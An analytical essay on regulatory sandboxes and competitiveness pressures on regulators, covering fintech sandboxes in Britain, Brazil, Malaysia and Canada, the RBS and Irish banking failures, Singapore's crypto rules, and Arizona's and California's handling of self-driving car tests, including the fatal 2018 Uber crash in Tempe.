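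Brazil's central bank began its first sandbox round in December 2021. It had room for ten projects, received 52 proposals and authorised seven. The bank wanted more competition in a market where four institutions do more than half of the lending. Yet the seven included projects from JP Morgan, the payments giant Mercado Pago and Itaucard, which belongs to one of those four institutions. Large firms can afford the lawyers and paperwork that a sandbox requires.

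The notes of the bank's sandbox committee show that officials were fairly careful about the rules. They excluded projects that would have needed new legislation and argued over whether a sandbox was the right tool for some of the others. The round was due to end in December 2022, but the bank extended some projects to December 2024.

### What the sandbox did for its firms

The best evidence on any sandbox is about funding. Cornelli and colleagues, economists mostly at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, collected data on how much funding British fintech firms raised between 2014 and mid-2019.

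Cornelli and colleagues compared the change in a firm's fundraising after it entered the sandbox with the change over the same period among firms that entered later. They could do this because firms entered in groups, about six months or more apart. Comparing sandbox firms with other start-ups would mislead, because the FCA picks promising firms, which might have raised more anyway, whereas the later entrants were also firms the FCA would choose. After cleaning the data and setting aside large companies such as HSBC, they had 56 firms.

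Entering the sandbox raised the capital a firm secured by about 15 per cent, or $700,000 at the average deal. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about half, or 3.1 percentage points from an average of 6.1 per cent. The effect appeared in the first quarter after entry, peaked in the third and had gone after about two years. Before entry, the earlier and later groups had followed similar paths. The researchers also matched 54 sandbox firms to 158 non-participants of similar age, location, industry, stage of business and sex of chief executive, and again found an increase of about 15 per cent. In the 2023 revision, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, they added that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and took out more patents.

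The 15 per cent figure is harder to interpret than the 50 per cent. Firms raised nothing in about 94 per cent of quarters, and the researchers handled the zeros by taking the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. The resulting coefficient mixes the chance of raising money with the sum raised, and its size depends on the unit of currency. Other statistical methods gave similar findings, so the direction of the effect is fairly reliable.

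A more serious problem is that a firm probably applies to the sandbox when it is nearly ready to launch, which is also when it looks for investors. If so, some of the extra money would have arrived without the sandbox. The lack of a difference before entry does not rule this out, because a firm about to seek funds would look like any other until it did.

### Investors and the stamp of approval

Cornelli and colleagues considered three reasons why entering the sandbox might help a firm raise money. The publicity might help, whatever the quality of the firm. Acceptance might show investors that the FCA had looked at the firm and liked it. Or the case officer's guidance might reduce the risk that the product would prove illegal.

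The study found little sign that publicity alone explained the gains. Small and young firms, which are the hardest for investors to judge, gained most. Entry to the sandbox also brought in more first-time investors and more from abroad, who know least about a British start-up. These patterns suggest that investors treated entry as a stamp of approval. Firms gained less if their chief executive already had a background in financial law, which suggests that the regulator's guidance was also valuable.

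The money started to arrive within a quarter of a firm's entry, when a six-month test would still be running, so investors were responding at least partly to the FCA's decision to admit the firm. The FCA admits firms on the basis of novelty, a plausible benefit to consumers and a sound plan, so admission does not show that the product is safe.

Fahy's interviews support this reading. Several founders reported that banks and investors took them seriously as soon as the FCA accepted them, before any test. In some cases, FCA staff introduced firms to potential partners or reassured them that a pilot was legal. One founder brought a hesitant insurer to a meeting with the FCA, and by that founder's account officials pressed the insurer to go ahead. Fahy found no evidence that the FCA's own risk checks were superficial, and most firms thought them demanding. But outsiders may assume that the FCA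 has checked more than it has. Brazil's central bank tried to guard against this by making participants tell customers that the product was experimental and had no official approval.

None of this shows whether consumers were better off. Investors back firms that they expect to make money, so a lender that found a way to overcharge could also raise capital and survive. A firm can also patent an invention that does consumers no good. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that it was too early to measure effects on consumers or on financial stability. Their results also don't show whether the FCA became a better or worse supervisor. Finding that out would require comparing complaints, customer losses and enforcement action at sandbox firms with those at similar firms authorised in the ordinary way.

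### What the regulators learned

The FCA evaluated its own sandbox in 2017. According to Allen, its report credited the sandbox with getting products to market faster and perhaps more cheaply, helping firms raise finance, allowing more products to reach testing, and building consumer protection into new products. Allen objects that the first three benefit the firms, and that the FCA supported the fourth partly by pointing out that it had worked with firms on tailored safeguards. That work does not show that the safeguards protected anyone.

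Fahy found better evidence of learning. Firms said their tests had informed the FCA's position on particular products, and the FCA has credited its sandbox experience with helping it develop a common British approach to cryptocurrencies. But firms did much of the drafting in the conversations that produced these lessons. The FCA sets broad principles and rarely tells a firm exactly how to comply. One founder had to write the test plan, test cases and risk register for a product with no precedent, while officials hinted at the gaps. Compliance standards developed this way may suit the firms that wrote them, and Fahy notes that letting financial firms fill in the details of broad principles contributed to the 2008 crisis.

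The FCA refused to compromise on its rules for the newcomers, and several firms complained that they had to send customers paper documents, a practice that suited established banks. Firms also found the FCA's enforcement officers much more sceptical than its innovation staff, and some were nervous about returning to the agency with a new product. Any friendliness the sandbox created seems to have stayed largely among the innovation staff. However, Fahy interviewed firms, which have little reason to complain that a regulator is too lenient.

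The FCA had no plan to compare different rules under controlled conditions, so a sandbox test might show that one firm served its customers without trouble but could not show what a stricter or looser rule would have done. Firms whose tests failed did not have to publish the reasons, so other firms and foreign regulators could not learn from the failures. Some firms said that junior officers with less legal knowledge and less authority to make decisions had replaced the experienced ones who ran the early rounds.

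Malaysia is the clearest case of a sandbox changing a rule. The law there required companies to check a new customer's identity in person, which made it hard to open an account online, especially in the countryside. The central bank let WorldRemit, a British money-transfer company, try remote checks under its supervision. The test went well, and the bank amended its rules so that money-transfer companies could verify customers remotely, including by selfie. The change counts as regulatory learning if it improved the rule. That depends on how much fraud followed, which the UN and Cambridge report does not cover.

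### Canada's permanent exceptions

Relaxed regulatory terms can remain in force after the sandbox test that justified them ends. In *Sandbox Fictions*, Sarro (2025) studied how Canadian securities regulators used sandboxes to oversee online cryptocurrency trading platforms. The platforms had a reason to join because ordinary Canadian law prohibited their activities unless a regulator permitted them. Each platform that joined received its own waivers and conditions.

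The arrangement protected customers from the worst danger, that managers would steal or lose the assets in their care, as happened at the Canadian exchange QuadrigaCX and later at FTX. The regulators were slow to address other risks. They acted when a problem resembled one they knew from ordinary securities, or after it had done enough damage to embarrass them.

The platforms then formally left the sandbox, but in early 2025, 19 of them were still operating under individual waivers, whose terms sometimes varied between platforms without public explanation. Regulators also tolerated trading in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, during 2023 and 2024, although they had publicly suggested that the waivers did not allow it.

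Canada's record is mixed. Without waivers, the regulators would have had to ban the platforms, write general rules or leave the platforms alone. Leaving them alone would probably have been worse for customers than granting waivers. But general rules would have been open to public comment and applied equally to everyone. When regulators grant waivers firm by firm, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adjustment from a favour.

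### When regulators tried to share a sandbox

The Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN), a group of regulators set up under the FCA's leadership, ran a pilot for firms that wanted to test products in several countries at once. The 17 participating regulators received 44 applications. Eight firms got as far as drawing up a test plan, but, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted, none produced one that met every country's requirements. If sandboxes had started a race to the bottom, the regulators might have settled on the loosest terms that any of them offered.

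The second attempt, in October 2020, involved 23 regulators and 38 applicants. Each applicant had to meet the entry criteria of every country where it wanted to operate. Nine passed the assessment, and GFIN reports that two reached live testing, which began in July 2021. Allen says no further group has followed.

The trial was close to a failure as a way of helping firms expand abroad. It is mildly reassuring about standards, since regulators evidently did not drop their own requirements to get the tests going. But the stakes were small, and a regulator that keeps its requirements for a start-up's payment app might relax them for an investment worth billions.

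### Cheerleaders or students?

One of Allen's two objections to sandboxes is that they give regulators skewed knowledge. Only volunteers take part, so officials learn nothing from firms that designed their products to comply with existing law, or from those that claim the law does not apply to them. The regulator then chooses among the volunteers, often without clear criteria.

Second, a regulator that gets most of its information from industry may absorb the industry's outlook, which Allen calls cognitive capture. A sandbox makes this more likely because the regulator has picked a particular firm, helped it and become partly answerable for its success. Allen calls such a regulator a "cheerleader", a term from fellow legal scholar Deirdre Ahern, and adds that officials who want "their" firms to succeed may be reluctant to share what they know with other regulators.

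Allen quotes at length the law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe, who takes the opposing view and supports sandboxes for AI products. Ringe argues that sandboxes bring new products to market sooner and give firms legal certainty. He also argues that officials can adjust a sandbox quickly, whereas legislation takes years to pass and is then hard to revise. In his view, testing under supervision catches dangers before a product reaches the mass market, and cooperation builds trust between firms and regulators.

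The evidence supports Allen on skewed knowledge. Regulators learn from very few firms, as the numbers from five schemes show.

| Scheme | Applications | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FCA sandbox, 2025 | about 95 | about 12 accepted |
| Malaysia's central bank, by 2019 | 59 | 7 in testing, 1 finished |
| Brazil's central bank, first round | 52 | 7 authorised |
| GFIN pilot | 44 | 8 reached test planning, none tested |
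| GFIN first full round | 38 | 2 tested |

Some of that skew is deliberate, since regulators want to see unusual products in a sandbox. It becomes harmful when officials treat the few products they see as typical of the market. The Canadian regulators tended to notice only familiar kinds of risk, which suggests that close contact with the platforms did little to broaden their view.

The evidence that regulators became cheerleaders for sandbox firms is weaker. FCA staff promoted these firms to banks and insurers, but the agency also rejected most applicants, held to its rules and kept a sceptical enforcement division. No one has shown that it later went easier on firms it had sponsored. The slow progress of the cross-border trials fits Allen's point about reluctance to share, but incompatible national laws would explain it equally well.

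The evidence for Ringe's arguments is mixed. Cornelli and colleagues' results are consistent with firms gaining legal certainty. Sandboxes also give officials flexibility, but the Canadian waivers show that officials who can adjust terms quickly can also leave them in place indefinitely. Fahy offers a better defence of sandboxes than speed. Many fintech founders had never dealt with a financial regulator, and the sandbox brought them under supervision early, while their products were still easy to change. Some redesigned a product after learning which rules it would trigger. Those firms received more oversight at that stage than they would have without the sandbox.

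The FCA may be under growing pressure to promote the firms it regulates. Its plans for 2026–27 include working more closely with the Treasury and the Department for Business and Trade to support British competitiveness and growth abroad. That comes close to a dual mandate, and it covers the whole industry, not just the dozen firms the FCA sponsors in a year.

### Would advice alone have taught as much?

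Many regulators run an innovation office, which answers firms' questions about the rules without relaxing any. The FCA had one before it had a sandbox, and the demand it saw there led it to create the sandbox. Comparing innovation offices with sandboxes comes closest to testing whether regulators had to offer leniency to learn.

Innovation offices reach many more firms than sandboxes do. By 2019 the FCA's office had worked with more than 600 companies, and a joint Dutch office had worked with about as many. The UN and Cambridge report put the number of firms in sandboxes worldwide at around 100, which looks low, since the FCA alone had accepted 118 by April 2019. An office can open with two or three staff, whereas a sandbox takes at least six months to design. Singapore's experience suggests that firms rarely need the rules relaxed. Its central bank advised 140 organisations about its sandbox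 and received 40 applications, but about 30 of the applicants either withdrew or went ahead without needing the sandbox.

Advice can also change rules. The Dutch markets regulator altered its interpretation of some rules and clarified others after talking to firms through its office. Fahy found that even inside the British sandbox, officials and firms worked out most legal questions before the live test started. Cornelli and colleagues' finding about chief executives with legal backgrounds also suggests that guidance was a large part of what firms gained.

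Allen concludes that regulators do not need to loosen rules to learn, and this is probably right for most of what the FCA learned. Malaysia was an exception, because while the law required in-person identity checks, officials could not learn through conversation how remote checks worked with real customers. A regulator needs to suspend a rule when the rule itself prevents it from seeing what it wants to know, but it can suspend that one rule for a fixed period without creating a standing scheme to advertise.

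Neither method works if officials don't understand what firms tell them. Firms in one country told the UN and Cambridge researchers that staff at the country's innovation office understood too little of the technology to give useful advice. Several regulators admitted that they struggled to recruit and keep people who knew both the law and the products.

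## London, Dublin and Singapore: financial centres that courted firms

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, supervised nearly all of Britain's financial firms, including banks far larger than anything in a sandbox. Ministers wanted London to remain a leading financial centre and pressed the FSA not to burden the firms based there. In October 2008 the government had to rescue the Royal Bank of Scotland, eventually putting in £45.5 billion. Ireland had spent two decades attracting foreign financial firms to Dublin. That same autumn it guaranteed €365 billion of its banks' liabilities, almost two and a half times its annual national income.

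Official inquiries in both countries later examined how the supervisors had behaved, with access to letters, minutes and staff lists that outsiders rarely see.

### A light touch in London

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) came under political pressure to regulate lightly. In May 2005 the Chancellor, Gordon Brown, promised businesses "not just a light touch but a limited touch", and the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained that heavy-handed supervision by the FSA was holding back innovation. To reassure Blair, the FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, replied in a letter that the FSA had only six people supervising HSBC, one of the world's biggest banks, and that American regulators devoted far more staff to banks of that size. The FSA's board saw the letter and did not object, according to the FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011).

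The law also required the FSA to have regard to the international competitiveness of British finance. This duty was weak, since it was one of several considerations and ranked below the FSA's objectives.

The FSA's approach suited the politicians. It set broad principles and relied on banks' managers and internal controls to meet them. From 2006 it offered well-run, cooperative firms a "regulatory dividend" of lighter supervision, which could mean fewer risk assessments or a lower requirement for capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. RBS received the dividend in 2006 and 2007.

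The FSA had seven people supervising RBS at the start of 2005. By October 2007 it had four and a half, because it had merged the RBS and Barclays teams and then moved staff to deal with the wider market crisis. That month, RBS and its partners took over the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, a deal that contributed heavily to RBS's failure. RBS had received little inside information about ABN AMRO beyond "two lever arch folders and a CD". RBS did not need the FSA's approval for the deal, and the FSA never examined in detail whether RBS could bear the risk. By June 2011 the FSA had 23 people supervising RBS.

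Between January 2006 and July 2007, the FSA's board discussed 61 major topics, only one of which concerned the soundness of banks. It focused mostly on whether firms treated their customers fairly.

FSA supervisors held 511 meetings with RBS between 2005 and its failure, slightly more than the average for its peers, but they were reluctant to challenge the bank. In 2005 they followed their usual practice and showed RBS's chief executive a draft of their letter to the bank's board. He asked for changes, and they accepted two that the inquiry thought they should have refused. One of these changes may have hidden from the board that the FSA had not always found its dealings with RBS's management constructive.

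Adair Turner, who became chairman of the FSA just before RBS failed, gave two different accounts of the pressure. In *The Turner Review* (2009), he called "light touch" something of a caricature and a phrase the FSA had never used. He blamed a philosophy, common among regulators, that markets correct themselves and managers are the best judges of their own risks. Two years later, in his foreword to the RBS report, he wrote that the FSA had also responded to political pressure for a light touch. He told a parliamentary committee much the same, according to *FSA chair blames government for light-touch regulation*.

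The FSA had an obvious interest in blaming politicians, and Euromoney's *FSA exonerates RBS executives and itself* mocked the inquiry for concluding that staff had competently run a bad system. The new government shared that interest. In *Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury, Mark Hoban MP*, Hoban used the report to attack Ed Balls, the opposition's economic spokesman, who as a minister in 2006 had promised to protect light-touch regulation. But the BBC's *Abdication at the Royal Bank* reports that two outside reviewers, a banker and a lawyer, checked the FSA's account of its own role. The strongest evidence also embarrasses the FSA, whose chairman had boasted of the thin staffing that the report condemns.

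### Dublin's duty to promote the industry

Irish law went further than British law by giving the central bank, which housed the financial regulator, a statutory objective to promote the development of financial services in Ireland, as long as this did not endanger financial stability. *The Irish Banking Crisis* (Honohan, Donovan and colleagues, 2010) examined the crisis that followed. Patrick Honohan, who had become governor of the central bank after the crisis, led the inquiry at the finance minister's request.

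Ireland's financial regulator spent considerable staff time on promotion, including "meet and greet" sessions with companies thinking of coming to Ireland. Its presentations to foreign firms described its approach as user-friendly. Its managers never accepted that this meant light-touch regulation, but *Tuarascáil ón gComhchoiste Fiosrúcháin* (2016), the report of the later Oireachtas inquiry, used that phrase.

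In Ireland, no more than two people directly supervised each major bank. The assets of the country's banks and building societies grew from €575 billion in 2003 to €1,412 billion in 2008, while the department supervising them grew from 44.5 staff to 48. Before 2008 the regulator never penalised a bank for breaking the rules meant to keep it sound. It had known since at least 2000 that one bank, which the inquiry could not legally name, had serious weaknesses in its governance and controls, and it was still corresponding with that bank about them when the crisis came.

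The inquiry also found that the regulator abandoned specific proposals under pressure. A 2004 law let it require financial firms to submit statements that they were complying with their legal obligations. When officials sounded out the industry in late 2006, it resisted very strongly. Industry bodies also went to the Department of Finance, which asked the regulator to discuss the matter further before continuing its consultation. The minister wanted an assessment of the effect on competitiveness, and the regulator dropped the plan.

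This comes close to Wei and colleagues' narrow definition of capture, since industry changed a decision through a known channel. It is less clear whether the change harmed the public. Honohan and colleagues thought that reasonable people could disagree about the merits of the statements, and they wrote only that the regulator's deference to banks might have amounted partly to capture. They found no evidence of corruption.

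In 2007 the regulator also shelved a code of corporate governance that it had drafted in 2005, officially because new European rules might soon require changes. It had asked 12 banks and building societies for their views in 2005, and those in the International Financial Services Centre, the Dublin district set up to attract international business, liked the code better than the domestic ones did. If the regulator was being lenient, the main beneficiaries were Irish banks that had no intention of leaving, not the firms that Dublin was courting.

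### Did courting firms cause the failures?

Ireland's crisis came from its own banks, not from the firms it had courted. The losses were on property loans, above all at Anglo Irish Bank and the Irish Nationwide building society, which had borrowed heavily abroad to fund a boom at home. Of the two official reports in 2010, the one by Honohan and colleagues called the problem "domestic and classic", and *The Regling-Watson Report* described the crisis as in crucial ways "home-made". The government had encouraged the boom with tax breaks for construction, and joining the euro had brought very low interest rates.

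The duty to promote the industry could still have done harm by making supervisors timid. Officials hesitated to restrain risky lending partly because they feared Irish banks would lose business to foreign competitors. Honohan and colleagues doubted the fear was justified, since almost all the foreign-owned banks operated through Irish subsidiaries that would have faced the same rules.

It is harder to separate hub pressure (political pressure to go easy on firms for the sake of a financial centre) from mistakes that supervisors made everywhere. Central banks and regulators from all the major countries made one such mistake when they agreed the rules on bank capital. On the stricter definition adopted after the crisis, RBS had capital of only about 2 per cent of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2007, against a later requirement of at least 9.5 per cent in normal times. The belief behind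 the rules was international too. In April 2006 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) stated that new ways of spreading credit risk among investors had made the financial system more resilient. In the same year it gave Ireland's financial supervision a glowing review.

London's politicians can take more of the blame for the choices the FSA made alone, such as the small supervision teams and the regulatory dividend. The neglect of liquidity, a bank's ability to pay its debts as they fall due, was another such choice, because no international standard existed and the FSA was free to write its own. According to the BBC, the FSA concluded in 2003 that its liquidity rules were inadequate but decided the next year not to make reform a priority.

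Turner's review compared bank supervision in Britain, the United States, Canada and Spain, which provides a rough test of whether such choices mattered. One American agency kept more than 30 examiners on site at a bank of Citibank's size, and two others added their own staff, yet American banks failed as well. Canada, like Britain, used far fewer supervisors per bank, but it came through the crisis fairly well. Turner thought this probably owed more to Canada's limit on bank borrowing and its compulsory insurance for riskier mortgages than to its style of supervision. Spain supervised intensively and also looked healthy in 2009, but three years later it needed European loans to rescue its savings banks.

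This counts against the simple claim that courting banks weakened London's supervision and that weak supervision made its banks fail. Banks have also failed in countries with little ambition to attract foreign ones, such as Sweden, where the crisis of the early 1990s followed a domestic lending boom. But four countries are too few to settle much, and regulators' staff numbers are hard to compare because some hire outside accountants to do inspections. The United States is also a poor example of a country without such ambitions, since by 2007 New York's politicians were openly worried about losing business to London.

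According to the Financial Services Authority, any proposal for much tougher supervision before the summer of 2007 would almost certainly have met complaints that it would damage London. Nobody made one, because the FSA's leaders, like regulators elsewhere, thought the banks were safe. The pressure may therefore never have changed a decision about RBS, although it gave officials a reason not to look for evidence that the banks were unsafe. The evidence of an effect on oversight is stronger in Dublin, where the regulator proposed stricter measures and then dropped them. Neither inquiry can show that stricter supervision would have saved the banks. Honohan and colleagues thought the measures most likely to have made a difference were much higher capital requirements for risky loans, imposed several years earlier, and a cap on property lending.

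### Splitting the promoter from the supervisor

The Irish central bank had to both protect financial stability and promote the financial industry, and the law seemed to put stability first. In practice, officials gave competitiveness far more weight than the law required. A regulator can immediately see the new offices and jobs that promotion brings, but can't see the crises that strict supervision prevents.

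The usual remedy is to separate promoting an industry from regulating it. The best-known example is the breakup of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which from 1954 both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed the reactors. Critics argued that the Commission could not judge the safety of an industry when its own success was measured by that industry's growth. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish it, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to another agency. The conflict between growth and safety remained, but it was now between public bodies with separate leaders, and outsiders can see that kind of disagreement more easily than a compromise inside one office.

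A split does not immediately change attitudes. Many of the new commission's staff came from the old one, and the presidential inquiry into the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant found signs that the old promotional outlook still influenced them. Similarly, when Ireland created its financial regulator in 2003, the central bank's supervision department moved across almost intact and kept its habits.

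Separating regulation from promotion does not protect a regulator from ministers. The FSA was never a promotional agency, and the pressure on it came from the Treasury and the prime minister's office. Blair would have found its six-person HSBC team just as attractive if another body had been advertising London abroad. A separate regulator also needs a budget and appointments that ministers cannot easily use against it. The same issue arises with AISI, which sits in a department that also courts AI companies.

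Britain abolished the Financial Services Authority (FSA) in 2013 and divided its work between two regulators. The Financial Conduct Authority took over the treatment of customers, and a new Prudential Regulation Authority took over the soundness of banks, so that complaints about mis-selling would no longer distract supervisors from banks' capital. Parliament also dropped the FSA's duty to have regard to competitiveness.

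### Singapore and crypto

Singapore kept its dual mandate. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the central bank and financial supervisor, and is also required by law to develop Singapore as an internationally competitive financial centre. Honohan and colleagues cite a comparison for 2005 in which Singapore spent €28 on regulation for every million euros of assets and Hong Kong €26, compared with €14 in Ireland and €10 in Britain. Small places have higher costs per bank, but Ireland is also small and spent half as much as Singapore, so a place can court financial firms without keeping spending on supervision low.

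In late 2021 the head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, Ravi Menon, said publicly that Singapore wanted to be a leading centre for cryptocurrency businesses. Several had already settled there, including Terraform Labs, which issued the stablecoin TerraUSD, and the hedge fund Three Arrows Capital. TerraUSD collapsed in May 2022, and Three Arrows failed within weeks. In November the exchange FTX failed, and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, wrote off its US$275 million investment.

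Singapore has since tightened its rules, with one set protecting people in Singapore who buy cryptocurrencies and another covering firms based there that serve only customers abroad. If the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) was only limiting the damage from the failures, the rules should have come after them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 February 2022 | MAS first publishes its position on firms that serve only foreign customers |
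| 5 April 2022 | Parliament passes the Financial Services and Markets Act |
| May–June 2022 | TerraUSD and Three Arrows Capital collapse |
| 26 October 2022 | MAS proposes protections for crypto customers in Singapore |
| November 2022 | FTX collapses |
| 23 November 2023 | MAS announces its final decisions on those protections |
| 4 October 2024 | MAS consults on the detailed rules for firms serving only foreign customers |
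| 30 June 2025 | Those rules take effect |

The protections for local customers seem to be partly a response to two major failures. MAS proposed them a few months afterwards, with the stated aim of strongly discouraging speculation in cryptocurrencies, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS to strengthen regulatory measures for digital payment token services* (2023). The protections cover how firms treat customers, who may trade, and technology and cyber risks. But MAS had already told crypto firms in January 2022 to stop advertising to the general public, so the failures probably strengthened an existing concern about small investors.

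The rule for firms serving only foreign customers is harder to explain as a response to the crash. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed regulatory approach, regulations, notices, and guidelines* (2024) traces it to the Act of April 2022, a month before TerraUSD fell. CMS's *Singapore's June 30 Hard Deadline for Crypto Firms Serving Overseas Customers* (2025) also traces the rule to the Act, disputing headlines that called it a U-turn.

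The rule requires these firms to hold a licence, but the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS, 2025) stated that it would "generally not issue" one, which makes the rule close to a ban. MAS explained that such businesses carry a higher risk of money laundering and that it cannot supervise a firm effectively if the firm's real activity takes place elsewhere. Some firms had asked for time to adjust or for lighter requirements for some licensees, and MAS largely refused, according to CNPLaw's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2022 and the proposed regulatory framework*.

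In the worked example, a government gains by being lax when most of the harm falls abroad. Iceland before 2008 shows how harm can fall abroad. European rules let the Icelandic bank Landsbanki collect about £4.5 billion from British savers through an online branch, while Iceland remained responsible for checking that the bank was solvent. *The Turner Review* explains that when Landsbanki failed, Iceland could not immediately pay what its deposit insurance owed, so the British government and Britain's compensation scheme met the initial cost.

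Singapore did the opposite and turned away firms whose customers were all foreign. It may have feared that a money-laundering scandal would hurt its reputation with the banks it most wants to keep, or it may have been responding to stricter international standards against money laundering. Some crypto businesses decided to move elsewhere, and the title of Singapore Law Watch's *Digital token service providers relocating should not be surprised* suggests MAS replied that the rule should not have surprised them. Singapore also gave up very little, since MAS knew of very few affected firms. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a company it badly wanted.

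Neither set of rules clearly fits the definition of regulatory learning, because no published account traces either to something MAS discovered by supervising crypto firms. The local protections come closest, since MAS had watched customers lose money. The rule for foreign business is based on a judgement about what MAS could not observe, and MAS began enforcing it more than three years after publishing its position.

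### Britain restores a competitiveness objective

In 2023 Britain brought back, in stronger form, a duty for its financial regulators to consider competitiveness. Under the earlier duty, the FSA only had to have regard to competitiveness. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gives the FCA and the PRA a secondary objective of supporting the international competitiveness and long-term growth of the British economy, particularly its financial sector, as far as this is compatible with their main objectives and with international standards. This is closer to the Irish law, which also made promotion a secondary aim.

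In November 2024 the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, told financiers that regulation since the 2008 financial crisis had in places gone too far in trying to eliminate risk. Two months later the Prudential Regulation Authority delayed Basel 3.1, the last part of the international capital rules agreed after the crisis, by a year to January 2027. It said the main reason was uncertainty about what the United States would do, and that it had also considered competitiveness and growth.

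That is a documented effect on the timing of a rule, but competition with the United States would probably have delayed the British rules even without the new objective. The European Commission, which is not bound by British law, postponed the part of the same standards that covers banks' trading, also to keep European banks from facing stricter rules than American ones.

Effects on day-to-day supervision would be much harder to detect. The public learned how few people had supervised RBS, and how rarely the FSA's board had discussed the soundness of banks, only after the bank failed and the FSA published an inquiry. The PRA could provide a useful check on the new objective by publishing every year the size of its supervision team for each large bank and the number of times it refused or delayed something a bank wanted to do.

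## Arizona and California: two ways to host self-driving car tests

A self-driving car can injure only the people near it, so the host of a test has good reason to supervise strictly. Arizona still attracted tests by promising companies little supervision, and in 2018 one of the test cars killed a pedestrian. Neighbouring California required permits and reports, and lost some cars to Arizona because of these requirements.

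### Uber leaves San Francisco

In August 2015 Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, signed an executive order telling state agencies to support self-driving tests on public roads. Companies had to have a licensed driver monitor each car, according to the Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. Yuma News Now reports that the order also told the state to eliminate "unnecessary regulations and hurdles". Ducey set up a Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee to work with the companies. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) gives the committee two aims, listing support for testing first: "to create the most supportive environment possible while also promoting public safety".

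California had required permits for self-driving car tests since 2014, but in December 2016 the ride-hailing company Uber was testing in San Francisco without one. Uber argued that the rules did not cover its cars because they needed constant monitoring, and California defined an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive without a person's active control or monitoring (Lincoln Daily News, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*). On 21 December the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars because Uber had not marked them as test vehicles (Schneider 2016, *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*).

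California's DMV offered to help Uber get a permit quickly, but Uber trucked the cars to Arizona the next day (The Register, *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona*, 2016). Arizona Governor Doug Ducey called California's rules "over-regulation" and said, "This is about economic development". He added, "California may not want you, but we do" (Associated Press, *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona*, 2016). The Arizona Department of Transportation advertised that the state required no special permits.

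Arizona's bid therefore concerned the things a supervisor controls. But Ducey had issued his order 16 months before Uber's cars arrived, and state law had not prevented tests even before the order. Many other states had no rules either. Arizona would probably have done little supervision even without a bid, but the bid made the lack of rules a selling point and gave officials a reason not to add any.

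### The crash in Tempe

By March 2018 Uber had 40 test cars in Tempe and employed 254 people to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency. On the night of 18 March, one of the cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The software then kept changing how it classified her.

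| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
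| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. When it finally predicted a collision, it held off emergency braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The car gave the person at the wheel no warning during that second. By the end of it, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within the braking limit that Uber had set. Uber had not designed the car to brake hard just to soften a crash, so the car sounded an alert, began to slow gently and hit her at 39 mph. Volvo had built the car with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber's system switched them off whenever its software was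 driving.

The driver was streaming a television show on her phone, which Uber's rules forbade. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. The driver had completed the same route 73 times, and people who monitor a machine that works well for long periods tend to stop paying attention.

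Uber had done little to guard against this. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of people in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. It had no safety department or formal safety plan. Managers could check for phone use on video from inside the cars, but they rarely did. In the few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule.

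The NTSB gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor safety culture, the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight", and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because of drugs. Uber had never submitted an application or a safety statement to the department, because Arizona did not require one. Seventeen days before the crash, Ducey had signed a second order that required a written statement from companies testing cars with nobody inside. The order did not cover Uber's cars, and the department had no process for checking whether the statements were true.

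### What California's officials could see

Federal regulators set safety standards for new vehicles, while states regulate drivers and the use of roads. A self-driving car doesn't fit this division because its software does the driving. The federal government had no safety standards for self-driving systems and only invited developers to submit assessments of their own safety. By November 2019, 16 had done so, although 62 held California test permits in January of that year. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that many companies will submit to scrutiny only when they need a permit.

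A company that wanted to test in California with a person at the wheel had to show that it trained its drivers and had already tested the car under controlled conditions. DMV staff could ask for more documents before granting approval. Companies also had to report collisions. These reports showed officials where the cars were failing in traffic, but not how often they nearly failed.

Each year the companies also had to report disengagements, the times when the driver or the software ended automated driving. Officials could see how often the technology needed help, and California DMV (2026) publishes the reports with the miles each company drove. However, the NTSB cited criticism that the reports reward the wrong behaviour. A company can lower its count by making its software less likely to hand over control, even when a handover is needed, which makes more cautious companies look worse.

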